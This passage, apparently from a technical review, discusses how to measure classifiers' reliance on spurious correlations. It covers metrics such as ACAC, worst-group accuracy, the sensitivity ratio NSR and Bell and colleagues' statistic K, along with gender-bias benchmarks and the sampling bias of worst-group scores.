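$$\mathrm{ACAC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c \,\in\, \{\text{pos},\,\text{neg}\}} \left[\mathrm{Acc}^{c}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{Acc}^{c}_{\text{conflicting}}\right]$$

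With planted names in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 75 reviews, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 54.3% on positive reviews and from 69.9% to 33.4% on negative ones. ACAC was therefore 33 points. With names in 1% of the reviews, the model misclassified every review with a conflicting name. ACAC can't rise further at higher frequencies, because it can't exceed the accuracy on the original reviews. An average over frequencies of 1%, 5% and 25% would miss the whole range in which the model's behaviour changes.

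Eshuijs and colleagues also varied the names' purity, the share of a name's appearances in which it agrees with the label. Purity is the shift level ρ among the reviews that contain the cue. Accuracy on reviews with conflicting names still fell by 4% when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and had a purity of 80%. Frequency and purity can vary independently, so a training sweep should report both.

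The distinction matters for interpreting a larger experiment on language models. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of three sizes on nine datasets, with a spurious pattern in 10% or 90% of the training examples. In one dataset, correct answers to questions about a document contained an irrelevant date and incorrect ones did not. The researchers trained 162 models in all, using three methods: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce good answers, and DPO and KTO, which teach it to prefer good answers to bad ones.

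Accuracy often fell as the share of spurious data rose from 10% to 90%. It fell sharply on document questions when the spurious pattern was that every preferred answer was "no answer". On mathematics problems it changed little, and sometimes rose. DPO and KTO did better than supervised fine-tuning in mathematics at both levels, while supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the document tasks, with accuracies of about 40% to 48% against 30% to 34%. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no one method is the most robust, and that a high level of spurious data doesn't always do much harm.

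The second conclusion needs care. In the dataset with dates, 10% and 90% are how often the pattern appears, and the date is a perfect clue whenever it does. The film reviews suggest that a perfect clue can have its full effect at a frequency far below 10%. A flat result from 10% to 90% could therefore mean that the models ignored the pattern, or that they had already learned it at 10%. Models trained at 0%, or separate accuracies for answers with and without the pattern, would help distinguish these explanations. The "no answer" dataset has a different problem. At 90% it contains few real answers to learn from, which could lower accuracy even if the model learned no spurious feature.

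### What the mean of a training sweep leaves out

Suppose that two training methods produce these accuracy gaps, in percentage points, at four training levels:

| Training level | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 12.5 |
| Method B | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12.5 |

The two methods have the same mean gap, but Method A is the better choice if ρ in the training data will be 80% or less and a much worse one at 90%, while Method B leaves a moderate gap at every level. The mean would be the right basis for a decision if all four levels were equally likely and the harm from a gap were proportional to its size. If a gap above 20 points would make a model unusable, Method B would be preferable, because Method A exceeds that limit at one of the four levels.

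A test sweep never has this problem, because the accuracies at any two levels determine the rest of the line. In a training sweep, Method A's results at 60% and 70% don't predict its result at 90%. Reporting the gap at every level, or at least the largest gap and the level where it occurs, preserves this information and takes little space.

### Signed and absolute averages

As in the ImageNet results, positive and negative gaps can cancel. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, found this when they used invariant risk minimisation to train classifiers on film reviews with planted actors' names. This method divides the data into environments and penalises a model for relying on relationships that change between them. In their main experiment, 5% of reviews had a planted name, with a purity of 100% in one environment and 85% in the other.

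The table shows how many percentage points accuracy drops when the conflicting name replaces the original. The last column is the mean of the absolute values of the two drops.

| Penalty | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | ACAC (signed mean) | Absolute mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
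| 75 | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 | 10.0 |

The strongest penalty is best by ACAC, but a penalty of 75 is best by the absolute mean. The strongest penalty made the model more accurate on positive reviews when they contained the name associated with negative reviews, so the model was still responding to the name, but in the opposite direction. That penalty also increased the drop in accuracy on negative reviews. For this reason, Grunenwald and colleagues recommend reporting the two classes separately.

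Averaging absolute gaps has a drawback too, because random errors no longer cancel. If the true gap is zero at every level and each measured gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the signed mean tends towards zero but the absolute mean tends towards 2.4 points. A moderate absolute mean therefore has to be compared with the absolute mean for a model that had no reason to use the cue, as with the edited X-rays.

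The same reviews also show how an average over test conditions can mislead. Across all reviews, with original, agreeing and conflicting names, accuracy was 73.9% for standard training and 70.4% with a penalty of 100. But the accuracy gap between agreeing and conflicting names was 29.6 points for standard training and only 5.5 points with the penalty. Standard training had the higher average because its gains from helpful names offset much of its losses from misleading ones.

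### Which levels to include, and how to weight them

Researchers have not settled on standard levels. Bissoto and colleagues list five widely used image datasets with training levels from 80% to 96% and test levels of 50%, 90% or 100%. The same level also affects different models differently. Planting names in 0.3% of reviews gave GPT-2 an ACAC of 33 points. The standard classifier in the table above, for which the researchers trained only the last layer of a network, had an ACAC of 18.6 points at a frequency of 5% and, in further tests, 16.0 at 10% and 29.1 at 25%. Averages over different levels are therefore not comparable, and even averages over the same levels can reflect very different parts of two models' curves.

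Ideally, the weights would reflect how strong spurious correlations are in the data that people actually use. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, tried to measure this. For each value $a$ of a spurious feature, they calculate how much knowing it changes the distribution of the label $y$:

$$\text{magnitude}(a) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y),\, P(y \mid a)\big)$$

KL divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are the same. The prevalence of bias is the share of examples with at least one feature value whose magnitude is above some threshold. In the Waterbirds training set, the magnitude is about 0.96 for water backgrounds and 0.43 for land backgrounds. Both exceed a threshold of 0.1, so every image counts and the prevalence is 1.

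At the same threshold, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 for the link between gender and skateboards in COCO, and 0.15 for the link between race and risk level in COMPAS, a set of criminal risk assessments. They argue that designed benchmarks exaggerate the problem by making every value of the spurious feature predictive. They say this requires the feature and the label to be about equally common, which is unusual in data that nobody designed.

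They then trained models on coloured digits with three patterns of bias. The table compares accuracy on conflicting examples for standard training and Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to the examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong.

| Bias in the training data | Standard training | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, low prevalence | 91.1% | 68.4% |
| Strong, low prevalence | 85.2% | 58.0% |
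| Strong, high prevalence | 48.5% | 65.6% |
| Mean | 74.9% | 64.0% |

Learning from Failure wins only in the last pattern, the one benchmarks use. If the other two patterns split the remaining weight equally, Learning from Failure has the higher average only when the last pattern gets more than about 59% of the weight. Which method looks more robust therefore depends on the weights.

There is little evidence for any particular choice. It comes from two datasets, COCO and COMPAS, with one spurious feature each, and the prevalence depends on the threshold. A bias with low prevalence can also still cause errors on the examples it affects. The actors' names in the GPT-2 experiment appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, far below the figures for COCO and COMPAS, but they made the model answer wrongly on a third of the reviews where they conflicted with the label. It would be sensible to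 include weak and rare correlations in a sweep and publish each result separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Using the variation instead of the mean

The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR) ignores the average level of a model's sensitivity and measures how much the sensitivity varies. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, designed it to identify the spurious features in a model that someone has already trained, using data from several environments such as hospitals. They assume that the spurious features have different averages in different environments, perhaps because the equipment differs, while the core features keep the same distribution everywhere. The calculation has three steps:

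1. Choose one environment as the reference.
2. In each other environment $e$, replace the value of feature $j$ in every example with a random value from the reference environment, and leave the other features alone. The sensitivity $S_j(e)$ is the average absolute change in the model's output.
3. Divide the variance of these sensitivities by the square of their mean:

$$\mathrm{NSR}_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_e[S_j(e)]}{\left(\mathrm{Mean}_e[S_j(e)]\right)^2}$$

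For a model that outputs a weighted sum of its features, $S_j(e)$ is the absolute value of the feature's weight times the average distance between a random value of the feature from $e$ and one from the reference. If the weight is 1 and the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a core feature has a sensitivity of 1.13 in every environment, so its NSR is 0. A spurious feature whose average is 1 unit above the reference average in one hospital and 2 units above it in another has sensitivities of 1.40 and 2.10, so its NSR is 0.04.

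If the weight were 100 times smaller, both sensitivities would be too, and the NSR would still be 0.04. Vlontzos and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the score can detect a spurious feature even when the model gives it little weight. But it also means that the NSR doesn't measure how much a model relies on the feature. For a model of this kind, the score depends only on the data, as long as the weight isn't zero. The NSR is better understood as a way to find candidate features, which would then have to be followed up with a test of the model's accuracy.

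The researchers also set out when the score fails:

- With only two environments, there is a single sensitivity besides the reference, so the variance is always zero.
- If the spurious feature's average is equally far from the reference in every environment, the variance is zero again. In the example, this would happen if one hospital were 1 unit above the reference and the other 1 unit below it.
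- When the shifts are small, the score falls with their fourth power, so halving them divides it by about 16.
- A feature that mixes core and spurious information can escape detection. An equal mixture has about a sixteenth of the score of a purely spurious feature.
- If a core feature differs between environments, as age would between a children's hospital and a general one, NSR wrongly marks it as spurious.

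In simulations that met the assumptions, with at least five environments and large enough shifts, NSR separated core from spurious features perfectly. The results on real data are much less convincing. One test divided bicycle rental records into five environments by month. The records had 12 features, and the researchers counted 8 of them as causes of demand. Of the seven features that the best versions of NSR ranked as most likely to be causes, an average of 75% were among those 8, compared with 67% for a random ranking. The 8 also include temperature, whose average differed by 6 to 9 °C between environments, so the data violate the assumption that core features stay the same. On a wine-quality dataset, the best versions scored 57%, compared with 55% for a random ranking.

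## Does a poor score show that the model relies on the spurious feature?

A low worst-group accuracy (WGA) shows that a model makes many mistakes on one group, but not why. Reliance on the spurious feature is one possible cause. The group may also be harder than the others, its class may be rare, its labels may be wrong, or the core feature may be hard to see. (In a small group, sampling error can produce a low score too.)

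### Separating reliance from other causes

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), which studies why models make more errors on some groups of people than on others, splits a group's expected error into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the given inputs. Bias is the extra error from using a type of model too simple to fit the group. Variance is the extra error from learning from a limited sample, and it tends to be larger for small groups. If one group is harder than another, meaning it has more noise, a model can have the same expected error on both only if it gets extra information or makes avoidable errors on the easier group. WGA can therefore be low even if the model ignores the spurious feature.

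We can test whether the model relies on the feature or the group is just harder by keeping the examples and changing the feature. The bird classifier from the worked example correctly classifies 65% of waterbirds on land. If we paste the same birds onto water and accuracy rises to 95%, the background caused most of the mistakes. If it rises only to 67%, the birds themselves are hard to classify. Training accuracy helps to rule out bias, which here means that the model type is too simple to fit the group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that models often had perfect training accuracy on minority groups but did poorly on new examples from them. Those models were flexible enough to fit the groups.

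A rare class lowers accuracy in a different way, because the model tends to favour the common label. Waterbirds make up 23% of the Waterbirds training set, and blond people 15% of CelebA's. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) noted that the usual WGA datasets are heavily imbalanced, and found that balancing the classes or groups did as well as the best specialised methods of the time. This suggests checking whether WGA recovers after the model is retrained on balanced classes.

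Balancing the classes also changes the group proportions. If we discard non-blond people from CelebA's training set at random until the classes are equal, the share of blond men rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied models whose last layer is retrained on held-out data. They attribute the gains from class-balanced retraining mainly to this change in group proportions, and found no gain over standard training when the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data. It is therefore better to compare groups within the rare class. The bird classifier gets 96% of waterbirds right on water and 65% on land. Both groups belong to the rare class, so its rarity alone doesn't explain the 31-point difference.

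Wrong labels lower the score of even a perfect model. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* compared CelebA's labels with values that new annotators agreed on. The original label was wrong for 17.0% of the images marked as grey-haired and 3.8% of the others. A model that recognised grey hair perfectly would therefore score only 83% on the images marked as grey-haired.

Even a low error rate in a large group can put enough mislabelled images in a small group to distort its score. CelebA's test set has 7,535 images labelled as non-blond men and 180 labelled as blond men. If 75 non-blond men, about 1% of them, had been marked as blond by mistake, they would make up 42% of the "blond men", and a perfect model would score 58% on that group. Relabelling the worst group by hand would reveal such errors, and is feasible for 180 images. However, Le and colleagues' Group DRO model agreed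 with the labels on 88.7% of blond men. Unless it had learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes, wrong labels can't explain why a model trained the standard way scores below 50% on the same images.

Lastly, a model may score poorly because the core feature is hard to see. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which the features are normally distributed and the spurious feature always agrees with the label in training. The worst group's error then depends on two terms, one for how much the classifier uses the spurious feature and one for how well it uses the core feature. Weak use of the core feature can therefore lower WGA by itself. A perfect correlation is an extreme assumption, but the same effect is plausible with weaker correlations. We can check for this problem by testing the model on birds against a plain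 grey background. If it also does badly on birds that it classified correctly on their usual background, it has not learned to recognise the birds themselves well.

Even if this explanation is correct, the model may still rely on the spurious feature. The harder the core feature is to learn, the more a model gains from using the spurious one. Reliance also depends on how easy the spurious feature is to learn. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, models relied almost exclusively on very simple features, such as background brightness or watermark opacity, and their accuracy on minority groups fell steeply.

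### When benchmarks disagree about the best method

The argument about blond men suggests a more general test. Suppose a second model of the same type is trained in a way that discourages use of the spurious feature. If it does well on the worst group, the group's labels and difficulty can't fully explain the first model's failure. To explain why benchmarks disagree, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) turned this comparison into a statistic in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*.

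They started with the WGAs that Yang and colleagues had published for many training methods on many datasets. If these datasets all measured resistance to spurious correlations, the methods should have ranked similarly on each. But results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. NICO++ contains photographs of objects, plants and animals in six contexts, such as grass, rock and dim light. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains a network's last layer on held-out data with equal-sized groups, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

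WGA varied across methods by similar amounts on both datasets, with a mean of 78.4% and a standard deviation of 6.2 points on Waterbirds, and 37.8% and 5.8 points on NICO++. This spread doesn't support the idea that the methods all reached the same high score on one dataset, making their order there random. The best method on Waterbirds also differs between evaluations. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, it was LISA, which trains on blends of selected pairs of examples.

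They propose three requirements for a benchmark, by which they mean a dataset together with a score:

1. **ERM failure.** Standard training must do worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of the group accuracies.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different training methods must get different WGAs. They measure this by the standard deviation of WGA across 22 methods.
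3. **Convergent validity.** The benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks about which methods are better, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues argue that the relevant property is how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task. This depends on how often the feature and the label occur together, how easily the model can learn the feature, and how easily it can learn the label. Mutual information, a common measure of association, covers only the first. Its value would be the same for a network given coloured digits in greyscale, even though that network can't use colour.

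### The statistic K

Bell and colleagues train the same type of model twice. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ has standard training. $M_{\text{RW}}$ has a reweighted loss, in which each example's weight is the size of the training set divided by the size of its group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land has a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land a weight of 1.4, so relying on the background becomes costly. K compares how well the two models predict the labels of the worst test group (WG):

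$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Suppose the worst group has two images. The standard model gives their correct labels probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and the reweighted model gives them 0.5 and 0.8. The log ratios are 1.61 and 0.69, which average 1.15. The published values are small enough to suggest that they are also per-image averages. If they are, and the logarithms are natural, Waterbirds' K of 1.32 means that reweighting typically multiplies the correct label's probability by 3.7, and CelebA's K of 2.39 means that it multiplies it by 11. A K near zero means that reweighting makes little difference, and a negative K means that it makes the predictions worse.

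To test K, Bell and colleagues altered the datasets in ways that should change it in a known direction:

- They strengthened the correlation between label and feature in Waterbirds and CelebA. K rose in both.
- They added random noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which makes the background less useful. K fell, as it did when they replaced the backgrounds with solid grey. When background and label were uncorrelated to begin with, the noise had no such effect.
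- They added noise to the birds, which makes the core feature harder to see. K rose.
- They randomly changed some of the background labels. K became less able to detect the correlation.

Mutual information did not change when noise was added to the birds or the backgrounds, because it depends only on the labels. Adding noise to the birds also confirms that a faint core feature can increase reliance on the background, since it made the birds harder to recognise without changing the link between background and label.

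They also built two datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds uses urban and rural backgrounds, and its K is also 1.32. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, with the region as the spurious feature. A simple classifier could tell animals from plants but could predict the region no better than chance, and K is 0.22. Weighting by group size also balances the classes, so a rare class alone could raise K. But Animals vs. Plants has the same class imbalance as Waterbirds and a much lower K, so imbalance probably explains only a small part of the 1.32. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tasks may differ in difficulty.

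### Which benchmarks pass

The table lists Bell and colleagues' results. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. Convergent validity is how quickly a benchmark's correlation with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows. For Waterbirds, the correlation falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference.

| Benchmark | Label and spurious feature | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
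|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair; gender | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | X-ray finding; race and gender | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | Bird type; background | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | Bird type; background | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment; group mentioned | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| CMNIST | Digit; colour | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
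| Animals vs. Plants | Animal or plant; region | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog; indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | Object; background | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | Sentence relation; negation | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| NICO++ | Object; context | −0.47 | 11.14 | not given | not given |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements because the version that Bell and colleagues used doesn't label the backgrounds. Its images come from nine broad ImageNet classes whose backgrounds are meant to correlate with the class, but the methods can use only the class labels. Standard training does about equally well on every group, so there is no clear worst group for the methods to improve. Their scores are close together and give little information about which method is better, so agreement with other benchmarks doesn't depend on K.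 *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) likewise omits worst-group results for ImageNet-9, the collection from which ImageNetBG comes, because that collection has no clearly defined worst group. Models may still rely on the backgrounds in ImageNetBG, but the benchmark can't detect it.

Bell and colleagues set no numerical cut-offs. ImageNetBG clearly fails on spread across groups, where it is far below all the other datasets. The line between passing and failing is much less clear for discriminative power, because ImageNetBG's spread across methods is 2.16 points and they accept Animals vs. Plants with 2.96.

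The results on NICO++ are the clearest evidence that a poor score need not mean reliance on the spurious feature. The best method has a WGA of only 37.8%, but K is negative, which means that reweighting against the spurious feature made predictions for the worst group worse. The low WGA may be partly due to the number of groups, because a minimum over many groups tends to be lower than a minimum over four. Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world, is a similar case with more practical importance. Models are known to do worse on its photographs from non-Western regions, and the methods that Bell and colleagues compared in detail had WGAs of about 59%. But K is low, so Bell and colleagues question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce this disparity.

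They also tried using K to choose a training method for a new dataset. The usual choice would be the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was Group DRO. Averaging only over the benchmarks they considered valid favoured ReSample, a form of data balancing, which beat Group DRO on six of nine datasets. The average gain was only 0.7 points, and if the two methods were equally good, ReSample would still win on at least six of the nine about a quarter of the time. Taking the best method from the benchmark with the closest K gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets. On MetaShift, however, it gave a WGA of 72.3%, compared with 75.9% for Group DRO and 80.0% for ReSample. K seems more useful for explaining a benchmark than for choosing a method.

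### What K can't settle

Computing K requires group labels, both to define the worst group and to train the reweighted model, and errors in those labels make K less reliable. K is also specific to a type of model. Bell and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model, for text, and they say that K is not comparable between the two. This weakens their verdict on MultiNLI, which fails only on convergent validity. They had only two text benchmarks, so they could compare MultiNLI with only one other text benchmark. A slope requires more than one comparison, so the slope for MultiNLI must include comparisons with image benchmarks.

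The choice of training settings seems to matter less. Replacing the reweighted model with one trained by Group DRO gave almost the same values of K (a correlation of 0.97), and so did changing the learning rate or batch size (correlations above 0.9). But all these versions of K work only if the second model relies less on the spurious feature than the first. In the simulation by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, large networks did poorly on conflicting examples even when the rare groups had extra weight. If both models rely on the feature equally, K will be near zero. A high K is therefore better evidence that a model relies on the feature than a low K is that it doesn't.

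Because K uses probabilities, it also depends on how confident a model is in its mistakes. If the reweighted model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the log ratio is 1.6 when the standard model gives that label 0.1 and 6.2 when the standard model gives it 0.001. The standard model is wrong in both cases, so its WGA would be the same.

### A high score doesn't show that the feature is ignored

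Accuracy only records whether the model ranks the correct label first, so a model can use a spurious feature without losing any accuracy. Suppose a bird's appearance adds 3 to the log-odds of the correct label, and the background adds 1 if it is aligned and subtracts 1 if it is conflicting. The model gives the correct label a probability of 98% on aligned examples and 88% on conflicting ones. It classifies both correctly, so WGA is 100% and the accuracy gap is zero. Now suppose bad weather reduces the bird's contribution to 0.8. The probabilities fall to 86% and 45%, and the model misclassifies every conflicting example. WGA on the clear images does not reveal this weakness because it does not measure the margin by which the model is right.

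(A high score is also uninformative if the test set contains no harmful shift in the spurious feature, which *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues is the case for many popular benchmarks.)

The spurious feature may also remain in a model's internal representation, where a later classifier can use it. *BiasFlow* tested this on CelebA with ResNet-18 networks. The researchers froze all but the last layer of each trained network and trained a new last layer on the original, biased data. They also trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the frozen representation. One of the networks had been trained with an added penalty that pulls the average representations of men and women with the same hair-colour label closer together.

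| Training method | WGA, original last layer | WGA, new last layer | Gender probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.9% | 40.0% | 93.2% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% |
| Group DRO with the penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 72.2% |

Group DRO almost doubled WGA, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers trained a new last layer. When they trained the new last layer on group-balanced data instead, WGA was roughly 79% to 84% for all the networks, including the one with standard training. The same frozen representations produced both high and low scores, so WGA measures the whole classifier rather than its representation alone. This matters because people often reuse a trained network and replace only its last layer.

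The probe shows that gender information is available, and the new last layer shows that training on biased data can produce a poor classifier from it. Neither result shows that Group DRO's original last layer used gender. *BiasFlow* makes this distinction, and notes that the balanced and biased last layers also differed in how they were trained. Probe accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. Women make up 61% of CelebA's test images, so a probe that always predicted "woman" would score 61%, about 11 points below the 72.2% in the last row.

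The penalty only partly solves the problem. When the researchers continued standard training of the entire network for 30 passes through the data, WGA fell to 42.6% for Group DRO and 44.4% for Group DRO with the penalty. When they reused the frozen networks to detect smiles, adding the penalty raised WGA for Group DRO from 74.0% to 79.6% but lowered it for three of the other five training methods. These figures are averages over three runs of small networks, so they are better evidence that a high WGA can be fragile than of how often it is.

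### Bias scores have the same problem

Measures of social bias also attribute a difference in scores to one feature, and other features can distort them in the same way. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* examined four sets of photographs used to measure gender bias in models that handle images and text. Some of these models answered questions about the person in an image, such as whether the person is selfish, and their score was the share of "yes" answers for images of men minus the share for images of women. For versions of CLIP, which match images to texts, the score measured how unevenly men and women appeared among the images retrieved for prompts such as "a photo of a doctor".

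The researchers first checked which other features differ between the photographs of men and women. With equal numbers of men and women, a classifier given only a list of the objects in the image predicted gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the dataset. With only the background, accuracy was 58% to 66%. With only the lighting, it was close to chance on three datasets and 60% on the fourth. The researchers then edited each feature without changing the person and recalculated the bias scores.

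Changes to objects and backgrounds had large effects. Hiding 10% of the objects changed the score of LLaVA-OneVision, a question-answering model, by 20% on average. Slightly blurring the background changed its score by 166% on one dataset but only 8% on another. Changes in lighting had little effect, mostly below 10%, which suggests that the scores don't change with every edit. Features that predicted gender better generally had larger effects, but the correlation was modest for question-answering models (0.31) and somewhat higher for CLIP models (0.54).

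The edits could also change which model looked best. On one dataset, hiding objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased of the question-answering models to the second most biased.

The largest percentages can mislead because they are relative to the original score. If men get "yes" answers 1 percentage point more often than women, a change of 166% moves that difference by only 1.66 points. The researchers excluded scores below 0.5 points, where the percentages would be unstable, but small scores above that limit can still produce large percentages. The percentages also ignore direction, so a change of 166% can mean either that the bias more than doubled or that it reversed. A score that depends on the background may still reflect a real disparity. If a model judges people by their surroundings, and men and women appear in different surroundings, it will treat them differently even if it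 ignores gender.

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* recommends reading each bias score together with its average change under such edits. It judges a model with a bias of 0.05 and an average change of 10% to be more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and an average change of 50%. The paper also suggests combining the two numbers as $\text{bias} \times (1 + \alpha\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change and $\alpha$ sets how much stability counts. With $\alpha = 1$, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the second ranks as less biased, contrary to the paper's judgement. The first model ranks better only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids having to choose a value for $\alpha$.

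## How much of a worst-group score is sampling noise?

A group's accuracy on a test set is an estimate of the model's accuracy on all examples of that kind, because the test examples may be easier or harder than usual. If the true accuracy is $A$ and the group has $n$ independent test examples, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. At a true accuracy of 90%, this is 3 percentage points for 100 examples and 6 points for 25. Each group's estimate is unbiased (its errors average to zero over many test sets), but worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest of several such estimates, so on average it is below the true accuracy of the worst group.

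### Why the measured minimum is too low

Let $g^*$ be the group with the lowest true accuracy. On any test set, the lowest measured accuracy can't be higher than the measured accuracy of $g^*$, because $g^*$ is one of the groups. Averaging over all possible test sets gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat A_g\right] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat A_{g^*}\right] = \min_g A_g$$

where $\hat A_g$ is the measured accuracy on group $g$ and $A_g$ the true one. The two sides are equal only if chance never puts another group below $g^*$.

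Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 90% on every group. Its expected WGA is about 87% for 4 groups of 100 test examples and about 82% for 20 groups of 50. These figures treat each group's sampling error as normally distributed, so the lowest of 4 groups is on average 1.03 standard errors below the true accuracy, and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below. Adding groups lowers the expected WGA because there are more chances for a group to score low by luck, and because each group usually has fewer examples. If we divide the same 1,000 images into 20 groups instead of 4, the same model's expected WGA falls from about 88% to 82%.

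Some benchmarks have many groups. For CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, *AGRO* (2022) describes taking the minimum accuracy over 16 combinations of the label and the demographic group mentioned. The lowest of 16 independent draws averages 1.77 standard errors below the mean. This gap should be somewhat smaller in CivilComments, because one comment can mention several demographic groups and so count in several combinations.

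The bias can also hide a real improvement, because it is largest for methods that make the groups equally accurate. Suppose standard training gives true accuracies of 98%, 97%, 95% and 87% on four groups, and another method gives 90% on all of them. The second method's true WGA is 3 points higher, but with 100 test examples per group, the expected WGA is about 87% for both. Standard training has one clearly worst group, so chance rarely changes which group scores lowest. With the other method, any of the four groups can score lowest by chance.

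### Can we remove the bias?

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, analyses the same problem for a maximum, and his results apply to a minimum with the signs reversed. For $M$ groups, the bias is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{g} \mathrm{Var}(\hat A_g)}$$

This limit is 5.2 points for 4 groups of 100 and 18.5 points for 20 groups of 50, compared with biases of about 3 and 8 points in the example above. The limit is too loose to use as a correction because it holds for any distribution of errors.

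Splitting the test set avoids scores that are too low. We find the worst group on one half and measure that group's accuracy on the other half. If the first half picks the wrong group, though, the second half measures a group that is truly better than the worst one, so the result is too high on average. (The cross-fitted estimate for subpopulations above a minimum size can err in the same direction.)

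van Hasselt illustrates both errors with an older experiment, in which researchers tried many settings of a classifier on an artificial problem where the true error rate was 50%. The lowest measured error rate was 41.7%, while a form of sample splitting gave 54.2%. The original researchers blamed the second figure on smaller training sets, but he argues that it reflects the general bias of splitting. He also shows that this bias can be larger than the one it replaces.

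For most distributions of interest, no estimator of the true minimum is unbiased for every possible set of true accuracies. The minimum switches abruptly from following one group's accuracy to following another's, and an unbiased estimator would have to account for where that switch happens. In practice, we can report the ordinary WGA with the group sizes and an interval, and use a split-sample estimate as a check because its bias runs in the opposite direction.

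### Differences between groups are too large

The same problem affects measures of how much accuracy varies between groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six of these measures, including the difference between the best and worst groups, the largest distance from the mean, and the variance. In simulations, all six were too high on average, because chance differences added to the real ones.

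For the variance, we can calculate the excess exactly. If $K$ groups have standard errors $\sigma_k$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2$$

Suppose a spam filter has a true accuracy of 90% for everyone, and we test it on 5,000 people. If we divide them equally into 15 age groups, chance alone gives the groups' measured accuracies a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If we divide them equally into 40 language groups, the standard deviation is 2.7 points. The larger spread across languages might lead us to conclude that the filter treats languages less equally than ages, even though there are no real differences in either case.

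Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting the average squared standard error, which they estimate as $\hat A_k(1-\hat A_k)/n_k$ for a group of $n_k$ examples. They set negative results to zero, which makes the estimate slightly too high again when real differences are small. The correction would also work for the standard deviation of group accuracies that Bell and colleagues use to judge benchmarks. It doesn't correct WGA, because it estimates the spread between groups and not the lowest group's accuracy.

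To get an interval, researchers often use the bootstrap: they draw new samples from the test set with replacement, recalculate the score on each, and use the spread of the results. For differences between groups, this adds noise a second time. The original test set already differs from the population by chance, and each new sample differs by chance from the original. If $A_k$ is the true accuracy, a resampled accuracy $\hat A_k^*$ has a variance of

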